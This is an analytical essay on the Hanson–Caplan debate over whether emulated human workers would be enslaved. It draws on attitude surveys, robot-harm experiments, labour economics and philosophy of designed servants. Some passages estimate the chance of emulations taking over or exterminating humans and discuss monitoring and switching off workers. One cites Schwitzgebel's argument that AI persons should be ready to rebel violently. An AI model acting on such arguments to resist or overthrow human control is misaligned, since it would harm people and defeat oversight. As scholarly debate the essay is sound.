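| Capacity to suffer | 87 | 90 | 54 | 64 |
| How bad it would be to harm one | 84 | 88 | 44 | 57 |

Participants thought digital humans were cleverer than chimpanzees, but that harming them was much less wrong. This is the best direct evidence for Caplan's claim that emulations would get less sympathy than mammals. However, few mammals are as likely to attract sympathy as chimpanzees, and participants might have thought harming a pig was much less wrong than harming a chimpanzee. They also disagreed with each other far more about digital humans than about chimpanzees.

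The most revealing number in the table is the 54 for capacity to suffer. Participants had just read that digital humans could suffer exactly as much as anyone else, so those who accepted the description should have answered 100, but many evidently did not accept it. Participants who thought digital humans could suffer also tended to think it was worse to harm them, which suggests that disbelief was more of a problem than indifference. If so, Hanson's emulations would have to convince people that they can suffer, but might not also have to overcome a prejudice against silicon.

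Four short exchanges of conversation raised the rating for harming digital humans by about 12 points. Some participants were probably being agreeable, because they were shown their earlier answers and invited to change them, and could easily guess what the researchers hoped for. Even so, participants do not seem to have had firm opinions on a question they had never considered before and had thought about for only a few minutes.

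Recruiting participants through Prolific, a website that many researchers use, may have lowered the ratings. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, ran the 2024 AIMS survey both on Prolific and with a nationally representative sample. Average concern for AIs was 2.51 on Prolific and 2.94 in the representative sample. That difference is about a tenth of the scale, whereas the gap between chimpanzees and digital humans was four-tenths. A better sample would therefore probably have narrowed the gap without closing it.

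### Being articulate may not be enough

Language models offer a partial test of Hanson's argument, because they are far more articulate than Kismet was. Ladak and colleagues showed 975 Americans short descriptions and pictures of 26 entities, including fourteen real AI systems. People thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated Jennie, a robot dog, highest of the AIs on this measure, but still far below an ant. They also thought mistreating any of the fourteen AIs was less wrong than mistreating an ant.

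None of the fourteen was an emulation, and ChatGPT usually tells people it has no feelings, which an emulated worker would not do. Participants also judged from two sentences and a picture, though many had presumably used ChatGPT. The result is still evidence against the idea that fluent speech alone would make people sympathise. A robot dog cannot argue for itself, but it looks like something people already care about.

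People's beliefs about a machine's inner life seem to matter more. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 people, who read about an AI that was sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. The stories described an AI rather than a copied brain, but an emulation would have both qualities. People might sympathise with an emulation that said it was in pain, but some might fear it if it also said it wanted to choose its own work.

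A few people have already made sacrifices for a program they believed had feelings. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had long conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA and became convinced that it was sentient. He found it a lawyer and went to the press, and Google fired him. Lemoine behaved as Hanson would predict, but his colleagues had access to the same system and did not join him.

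### What people say and what they buy

Two surveys bear on Caplan's comparison with vegetarianism. In 2017 the Sentience Institute found that 47 per cent of American adults agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses. Agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University doubted this, so they put the statement to a sample of their own, and 47 per cent agreed again. Nearly three-quarters of those in favour said they had known that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses.

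Hardly any of the ban's supporters can have been acting on this opinion. In the representative AIMS sample of 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that 90 per cent of people ate meat and only 3 per cent were vegetarian or vegan. Even if every vegetarian and vegan supported the ban, more than nine in ten of its supporters would still eat meat or fish. Americans buy roughly 100 kilograms of meat per person each year.

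Support for banning slaughterhouses fell sharply, to about 16 per cent, when Rethink Priorities, a research group, later gave people arguments for and against a ban and asked them to explain their reasoning. Like the original slaughterhouse question, the AIMS questions can be answered by quickly agreeing with a kind-sounding statement, so the figures for sentient AIs may be just as fragile.

However, how people vote matters as well as what they buy. Someone who gives up bacon makes almost no difference to pigs, but a law binds everybody, so a meat eater can sensibly vote for a rule that he would not follow alone. In 2018 about 63 per cent of Californian voters supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, although many of them must have been buying these products. Voters were less willing to end the killing. In 2024 about 64 per cent of Denver voters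 rejected a proposal to close the city's only large slaughterhouse.

These votes suggest that Caplan is right to distrust surveys, but that surveys are not worthless. People voted to make animals' lives somewhat better at a modest cost to themselves, but refused to stop using them. The AIMS answers show a similar preference for welfare standards over rights. If voters treated emulations as they treat farm animals, we would expect rules against torture long before a right to quit.

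### Robots that beg

A commenter on Caplan's Econlib post argued, conversely, that people will say emulations are just programs but will treat one as human after a little contact with it, if it truly acts human. Psychologists have tested something like this by asking people to hurt machines.

The best-known experiments copy Stanley Milgram's obedience studies from the 1960s. In one version of those studies, 65 per cent of participants gave another person what they believed were 450-volt shocks. In 2005 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues replaced the victim with a small Lego robot that shook and begged participants to stop. All twenty participants gave it the maximum shock. Some said they felt sorry for the robot but continued when the experimenter urged them to.

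Mel Slater and colleagues (2006) had participants give shocks to a virtual woman, much like a video game character. She protested as the shocks grew stronger, and everyone knew she was not real. Of the 23 people who could see and hear her, 17 gave all twenty shocks and six stopped early, three of them just before the last one. The eleven who communicated with her only by text all gave every shock. Those who saw her showed signs of stress in their heart rate and sweating, and about half said they had thought of stopping. People can evidently feel for a character they know is not real, but most of these participants did not feel enough to stop against the experimenter's wishes.

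In another experiment, Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked people to switch off a small humanoid robot after working with it. The robot begged 43 of them not to, saying that it was afraid of the dark, and 13 of those left it on. When the robot said nothing, everyone switched it off. Some of the 13 said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next, or worried about making a mistake.

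Children in a Japanese shopping centre blocked a robot's path, kicked it and called it names, and carried on when it politely asked them to stop. When Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed some of them, most described the robot as more like a human than a machine, and about half believed that it could notice what they were doing to it. Thinking that their victim had a mind did not stop these children from being cruel, just as it did not stop some masters from whipping their slaves for insolence.

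None of these machines was an emulation, and the adults had good reason to think that nobody was suffering, so they may have behaved sensibly. Hanson could say that how people treat a toy for a few minutes is little guide to how they would treat someone who has worked with them for years and knows them well. But most of these people did not leave the robot on or stop the shocks, even though they had almost nothing to lose by doing so. An owner who spared an emulation might lose much of his income.

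### How to find out before there are emulations

Researchers could test the two predictions against each other without an emulation. They could have participants exchange messages for several weeks with a partner who is always human. Some participants would believe from the start that the partner was human, others that it was an emulation, and others that it was a game character. Each participant would then decide how much of their own money to give up to spare the partner a night of tedious work or a series of painful noises.

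Hanson should expect people to pay nearly as much for the supposed emulation as for a human, while Caplan should expect them to pay about as little as for the game character. The researchers could test Caplan's point about *The Twilight Zone* by telling some participants only at the end that their partner was an emulation. If he is right, people who had been ready to pay $20 would then offer almost nothing. The researchers could also raise the cost of showing mercy, since people who would give up $5 out of sympathy may not give up $500.

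Such an experiment would have to deceive people, and many might not believe the emulation was real. More natural evidence may come from animals, because scientists will probably emulate a mouse long before they emulate a person. Many countries require researchers to justify experiments that cause pain to living mice. If an emulated mouse squeaked and fled from the same things as a living one, and ethics committees still let people do anything to it, Caplan's prediction would look much stronger.

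## Whether emulated workers would be enslaved

If an ethics committee ignored an emulated mouse's squeaks, that would confirm only part of Caplan's forecast. Owners would also have to gain from enslaving emulations, because even people who feel nothing for a worker will usually hire him if that is cheaper than forcing him to work. On 19 July 2016, Caplan explained on Econlib why he thought slavery would be profitable and nothing would stop it.

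### Caplan's argument

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so their legal systems would not either.
2. At the start, humans would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. If neither morals nor law stood in the way, self-interest would guide them, and slavery would be one of their options.
3. Apart from morals and law, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that the owner does not know how much they can do.
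4. Copying would remove this ignorance. An employer could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and see what they achieved. He could then threaten every later copy with horrible pain if it did worse.
5. Nothing would later reverse this. Treating emulations nicely would cost more and more as their economy grew, and workers bred for docility, like farm animals, would not organise a rebellion.

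Surveys give some support to the claim that people would feel little sympathy for emulations. The claim that owners have a selfish reason to be kind only when they don't know what a worker can do is much weaker, because fear can spoil careful work even when they know exactly. A terrified emulated surgeon may operate worse even if her owner has a perfect record of her past operations.

### Who would agree to be scanned

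Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that people would not volunteer for a destructive scan unless they expected decent treatment. A surgeon at the height of her career, for example, is unlikely to give up her body if she expects to wake as a slave.

Hanson later turned this objection into an allegory in *Imagine A Mars Boom*. Companies need a thousand superb workers to process an extremely valuable material on Mars. The trip is one-way, and many people on Earth think of Martians as aliens whom moral rules do not protect. Slavery might get more work out of each Martian, but the best workers would be much less willing to go, and many governments might not let them. Hanson guesses that the Martians would be free, rich and famous.

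The allegory leaves out copying. Someone who wants a thousand Martian slaves has to trick or force a thousand people, but one stolen scan could supply a million emulated slaves. Hanson had already noted in his slavery post on Overcoming Bias that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill a whole slave sector. Consent therefore protects volunteers only if everyone who ever holds a copy keeps the promises made to the original. Hanson also expects destructive scans of the most promising young children soon after the first volunteers, and a small child cannot judge whether to trust such a promise.

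Skenazy (2016), in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, reports that Caplan told the Soho Forum that very few people would accept biological death so that a computer simulation of them could exist. Hanson answered that the idea might become attractive once many others had done it and their emulations talked and acted like real people. If Caplan is right, employers will have few brains to choose from and will be less likely to find the docile geniuses he expects.

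Matt Cederholm, commenting on Caplan's post, suggested that employers could copy people who enjoy servitude. Such people might volunteer even if they knew what to expect, so Hanson's objection would not apply to them. But the employer would have to find someone willing to serve, willing to lose their body, and among the best in the world at the job.

### Testing a worker by copying her

Suppose an employer makes thirty copies of a bookkeeper, gives them all the same accounts and threatens to delete the slowest. Because the copies have the same ability and the same work, the employer can tell idleness from bad luck, which slave owners could rarely do. If twenty-nine copies finish by noon and one finishes at four, the last one probably was not trying. Caplan wrote on Econlib that such accurate information would create "ideal conditions for heavy use of negative incentives".

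The copies may still hide what they can do, because each knows that a good result will become the quota for every later copy. Since they all think alike, if one would hold back, the others may do the same without communicating. The threat of deletion could break this unspoken agreement, because a copy who works slightly faster than the rest survives, but it works only if she fears deletion. In *Book Review*, a review of Hanson's book, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that Hanson expects many emulations to be relaxed about deletion, since a deleted copy leaves many others much like her. Employers who want short-term workers with this attitude would lose that threat and have to rely on pain.

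Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Caplan's post, objected that an employer would have excellent information only if tasks were fairly uniform and stayed so for what emulations experience as a long time. A bookkeeper may do similar accounts for years, but when a designer solves one problem in ten days, her employer learns little about how long the next should take her. Hanson pointed out, in a comment on Caplan's first review, that in many jobs people also become more useful as they learn about particular customers, tools and suppliers. An employer who tests a newly copied worker therefore learns little about a colleague with ten years' experience.

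The employer could copy the experienced worker and test her too. If running a copy costs 40, a test with thirty copies costs 1,200. That is almost nothing if a million copies will do the same job afterwards, but it is a lot to spend on finding out how hard one specialist is working on one problem. Caplan's method therefore looks much better suited to routine work in huge volumes than to the varied jobs Hanson expects most emulations to do.

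### Who would watch the workers

An owner who knows what an emulated worker can do still has to check that she does it, and she would experience years between a human's daily checks. McCluskey compared these gaps to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. He thought top managers might do thousands of years of work between checks, though they would have to run at least several hundred thousand times as fast as a human. A company that waited for human decisions would probably lose to one that gave its managers more discretion. It might also lose to companies that emulations had founded and made rich before humans could react.

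The owner could use emulated overseers instead. McCluskey expected these overseers to show their workers the same empathy that human managers show theirs. He asked why an emulation would care about its own future if it thought emulations had no real experiences.

He may be too hopeful about this. On many plantations, the driver who whipped the field slaves was a slave himself. Employers could also easily choose overseers for their lack of sympathy, as Caplan thinks slave owners did, because one callous overseer could be copied for every workplace. A commenter on Overcoming Bias put psychopaths at about 1 per cent of the population, so an employer would not have to search for long. Once the overseer was in place, though, an employer who could not follow the work could not easily tell whether the overseer was raising output, cheating him or mistreating workers for pleasure.

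Hanson accepted that monitoring workers and preventing their escape would become easier in a world of emulations. Humans might also keep control of the hardware, which would let them switch off workers even if they did not understand what those workers were doing. But switching workers off is a crude way to manage them, since it stops their good work along with the bad.

Caplan's confidence that human control would last is hard to reconcile with an argument in his own first review, which was that emulations live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of them had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance for the whole year would be around 40 per cent, which implies about a hundred generations. In his account of the Soho debate, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of emulations exterminating mankind within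 a year. Hanson commented that he had meant 30 per cent at most.

Caplan avoids this danger by assuming that the workers would be docile. But if docility made a takeover ten times less likely, or 0.05 per cent per generation, the total chance would still reach about 40 per cent after ten years instead of one. This calculation is crude because it assumes the same risk in every generation, and a society that has been stable for ninety generations may be harder to overturn. Still, docility would have to be nearly perfect for human control to last even a few decades.

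### The farmer's sum with emulated workers

The farmer gained by using force because a free man cost him 70 a year, while a slave's upkeep cost 40. Suppose that competition between copies pushes an emulation's wage down to 41, while her hardware and power cost 40. Force would then save only 1 in wages but still cost 20 in lost output and guards, so the owner would do better to hire her.

| Arrangement | Output | Wage or upkeep | Guards | Owner keeps |
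|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free worker | 100 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
| Slave under guard | 90 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Docile slave who works slightly worse | 95 | 40 | 0 | 55 |
| Docile slave who works as well | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Docile slave who works harder under threat | 110 | 40 | 0 | 70 |

Caplan expects something like the last row. If docile copies need no guards and produce 110 under threat, slavery yields 70 against 59 for free labour. Without guards, slavery is more profitable whenever output stays above 99. Enslaving the accountant could reduce her output by up to half before free labour became more profitable, but for an emulation who would earn 41 if free, the limit is only 1 per cent. Whether slavery is more profitable for such emulations therefore depends almost entirely on whether people work better or worse under threat.

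Competition would make this difference matter even more. Suppose employers have added copies until the last one's work is worth only about 41. If threats raised her output by a tenth, a slave owner would spend 40 and get 45.1, and employers of free workers could not match his prices. If threats lowered it by a tenth, he would get 36.9 and go bankrupt. Competition could therefore spread slavery to a whole industry, as Caplan fears, or eliminate it.

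A commenter on Hanson's slavery post on Overcoming Bias considered an even smaller gap, with wages only 0.1 per cent above subsistence. Monitoring that cost 0.1 per cent of upkeep would use up the whole saving. The commenter added that even a slight preference among customers for the products of free labour would then make hiring more profitable. Weak sympathy might therefore be enough to prevent slavery if owners gained very little from it. In the table, hiring would be more profitable than owning a docile slave who worked equally well if customers paid 2 per cent more for goods made by free workers. If threats raised the slave's output to 110, customers would have to pay over 11 per cent more.

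However, Hanson's estimates allow wages of up to about four times the hardware cost. In this example, even a guarded slave is more profitable than a free worker who earns over 60, or one and a half times the cost of upkeep. Low wages therefore protect emulations from slavery only if they are very close to subsistence, and the most skilled workers would be the most tempting to enslave because they earn the most above it.

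Hanson also argues that employers could get most of what they wanted without slavery. Hungry people used to sell themselves or their children, but an emulation short of money can run at half speed for half the cost and stay free. An investor who pays to train and copy a worker can get his money back through debt. If each copy earns 41 a day, pays 40 for her hardware and starts life owing him 1 a day, he collects all he would have saved by owning her. Slavery gives him more only if fear makes her produce more.

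### Docility

Caplan thinks docile slaves are more profitable. As evidence, he pointed out on Econlib that owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile. Frederick Douglass's master sent him for a year to one such breaker, a poor Maryland farmer named Edward Covey. Douglass says in his *Narrative* that some owners let Covey have a slave's labour for free in return for this training. Overwork and whipping broke Douglass for a time. He lost his wish to read and spent his Sundays in a stupor. About six months into the year he fought back, and Covey never whipped him again.

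An employer of emulations would have to break only one worker. The same commenter on Hanson's slavery post imagined an owner who raises an emulation under constant punishment, copies it, and then only has to pretend that he will keep punishing the copies. If he deleted each copy within a few weeks, none would have time to recover its courage. But breaking a worker can also destroy the wish to read, and a worker without that wish would not be much use as a researcher.

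Copying also lowers the cost of treating workers well. Alexander describes an emulation who takes a holiday every day while a thousand copies of her work for twenty-four hours before the employer deletes them. The copies all remember a life of leisure. If the holiday costs 500, it adds 0.50 to the cost of each copy. An employer who needs willing workers can therefore get them without breaking anyone's will, though most people would find the arrangement alarming for other reasons.

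Hanson replied to Caplan on Overcoming Bias that free workers would have an advantage whether or not employers insisted on extreme docility. Employers would put docility above all other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, which would itself be a serious disadvantage of slavery. If they did insist on extreme docility, they would get workers who were bad at being creative, thinking carefully, taking the initiative or inspiring others.

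This overstates how often slaves must rebel for docility to be worth having. An owner who pays 10 for guards saves that 10 with a docile slave, even if nobody has rebelled for years. A docile slave who produced only 85 would leave him with 45, more than the 40 he keeps from a guarded slave who produces 90. But a free worker at a wage of 41 would leave him with 59. Caplan's example of slave breakers shows that owners preferred docile slaves to defiant ones, which is undisputed, but he also needs to show that owners would prefer docile slaves to free workers.

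Direct evidence on docility is scarce. Hanson found no data on docility among slaves, so he looked at how it relates to the five standard personality factors. Docility belongs to a group of traits called passivity, which is associated most strongly with neuroticism, and also with more agreeableness and less openness. Of these, only agreeableness suggests better work in most jobs today. Hanson also found that slaves in the American South sold for more if the seller guaranteed that they would not run away, so buyers paid for at least one part of docility.

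Caplan thinks employers would not have to choose between docility and talent, because they could pick from everyone alive. Suppose that one person in a million has the talent an employer wants, one in a thousand is docile enough, and the two traits are unrelated. Among eight billion people, about eight will have both. But by hiring only from those eight, the employer rules out about 7,992 others with the required talent, almost certainly including the best of them. If talented people are less docile than average, the employer may find nobody.

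Hanson pointed out that a few actors, musicians, athletes and writers already supply the whole world, and that the public can choose them from everyone alive. These people are not extremely docile, which is reasonable evidence that those at the top of a field are hard to replace with more obedient workers. But they are all free to quit. A record company gains little from a singer's docility if a rival can hire her away, whereas an owner would keep the whole benefit.

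Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about how docile emulations would be. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson lists what Caplan expected of them: they would own nothing, never disagree with each other, form groups only when told to, and be upset only by disappointing their masters. Hanson said that the most productive people he knew were nothing like this, and asked Caplan to name any worker or group that was. Skenazy reports that at the Soho Forum, Caplan compared emulations to dogs, which humans bred from wolves. But breeders changed wolves over a very long time, whereas employers in Hanson's scenario can only pick a human who already exists and make a few tweaks. Some humans are very obedient, but hardly any fit Caplan's whole description.

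### Is it wrong to make a contented servant?

Caplan thinks nobody would be wronged, because emulations would not be conscious. Dan Hill, commenting on Caplan's post, asked what one could leave out of a human mind to remove consciousness and still have a perfect substitute for a human worker. Jan Mikkelsen thought it reasonable to consider emulations conscious if employers could discover their abilities by torturing them. Caplan could answer that a program might behave exactly as if it were in pain yet feel nothing. But nobody knows how to check, and even a one-in-ten chance that he is wrong would be very serious if there were billions of these workers.

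The harder case is an emulation that is conscious and wants to serve. *Designing People to Serve* (Petersen 2011) defends making such beings. Petersen imagines a machine that builds people to order, out of metal or flesh, with whatever inborn desires the customer chooses. He argues that it would not obviously be wrong to order a child much like one's own, one who disliked tobacco and loved mathematics, or someone who took great pleasure in making others happy. He then asks why it should be wrong to order someone who loves doing laundry as much as others love sculpture.

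One objection is that the designer has taken away the servant's autonomy. Petersen replies that nobody chooses their inborn desires. Evolution might one day produce humans who loved mathematics, and they would be no less free than people are now, so an exact duplicate from the machine would be equally free. He also argues that customers would not be using the servant merely as a means, because she would be pursuing her own ends too. He thinks she could reason herself out of her love of laundry, as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating, and that it would then be wrong to make her continue. If fashions changed and nobody wore clothes, he thinks people would even have a duty to dirty some for her.

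Another objection to creating a person who loves doing laundry is that she would lead a poor life. Petersen says that this might be a reason to order a sculptor instead, but that the laundry lover would not be wronged, because the sculptor would have been a different person. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. He argues that if it were wrong to create a worthwhile but imperfect life, only people who could expect to give their children the very best lives should have any.

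Emulations do not fit this defence neatly, because each is a copy of someone with a past. Petersen distinguishes his case from brainwashing, which overrides desires a person already has. A butler who loves his work and agrees to a scan has not been brainwashed, so Petersen's defence applies to the butler's copies at least as well as to the laundry lover. But if technicians tweak an ambitious lawyer until she loves filing, she is much closer to a victim of brainwashing. The defence covers Caplan's scenario even less, because owners there would threaten workers with horrible pain, and Petersen thinks it wrong to design a person for a predictably miserable life.

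Several philosophers think that contentment is not enough. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any morally relevant respect, and so would deserve similar consideration. We would probably have extra duties to them because they would owe their existence to us. A later chapter by Schwitzgebel and Garza, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, says that anyone who designs such an AI should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers might impose. They especially worry that designers will be tempted to make it want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for them.

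Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, goes further, arguing that self-respecting persons should be ready to rebel, even violently, if others oppress them enough. He holds that creating delighted servants would be ethically equivalent to creating a master race and a race of self-abnegating slaves. On this view, the docility that Caplan thinks would keep humans safe is the main thing wrong with his scenario. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, likewise argues that designing willing servants who have moral status would violate their autonomy.

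Much of this disagreement comes from different moral theories. A post by rgb on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes Lucius Caviola, who says that some versions of utilitarianism would permit keeping such beings captive if they were happy and did not want autonomy, while other theories would forbid creating them. Caviola asks readers to imagine genetically engineering a group of humans who wanted to be our servants, and expects that this would feel wrong even if they were happy. Petersen admits that he too sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy here", but he distrusts the feeling because people have often felt the same way about others who merely looked or worshipped differently.

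The right to quit is a useful test of whether a servant is really content. If she is, her employer loses almost nothing by giving her that right, because she will not use it. An employer who refuses must think that she might want to leave. Petersen's defence requires this right in practice, since he would let her stop if she changed her mind. Caplan was willing to bet that no large country would give any AI this right.

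Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) explains why such a right might achieve very little. A free worker on subsistence wages and a slave both get only what they need to keep going. Even if the law raised wages, investors could copy the most compliant workers until they had people who volunteered to work for nothing or gave any extra money back to their owners. Bostrom therefore doubted that much depends on whether emulated workers are legally free, and thought it more important whether they would enjoy their lives. He also worried that competition might eventually replace conscious minds with unconscious ones, leaving a rich, technologically advanced society with nobody in it to benefit. Caplan would be happy for the workers to be unconscious, because he expects humans to be there to enjoy the wealth.

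### What each mix of motives predicts

| How people feel about emulations | What earns owners more | Likely treatment | What a strong wish to dominate would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Free workers | Freedom, with laws against cruelty | Petty rules from some managers |
| Sympathetic | Forced workers | A ban on slavery where voters will bear the cost, and illegal copies elsewhere | More resistance to the ban |
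| Indifferent | Free workers | Wages and some choice, but little protection for anyone who is no longer useful | Some owners who keep slaves because they enjoy it |
| Indifferent | Forced workers | Slavery for most, as Caplan expects | More cruelty than the work requires |

These outcomes could coexist, because threats may raise output in one job and lower it in another. Hanson allows that slavery would probably be more efficient for some jobs. If the law allowed slavery and only 1 per cent of a trillion emulations did such jobs, there would be ten billion slaves, more than the number of humans alive today. Even if Hanson is right that most emulations would be free, the future could contain far more slavery than the past.

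Hanson suggested that a wish to dominate could lead owners to demand extreme docility, but an owner who enjoys overruling others may soon get bored with a servant who always agrees. Firms with thin profits could hardly afford to indulge a preference for either kind of worker, though the first human owners might be rich enough to do so.

Indifference would be most dangerous for emulations who had stopped working. Alexander gives the example of one with $10 in savings, whose hardware costs $100 a year at normal speed. At a thousandth of that speed, the hardware costs 10 cents a year, which 1 per cent interest on the savings would cover. The emulation would then experience about a week every twenty years. Because it no longer works, its skills give others no reason to treat it well, and it is far too slow to resist anyone. Without a law to protect it, anyone who felt no sympathy for it could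 delete it and keep the $10.
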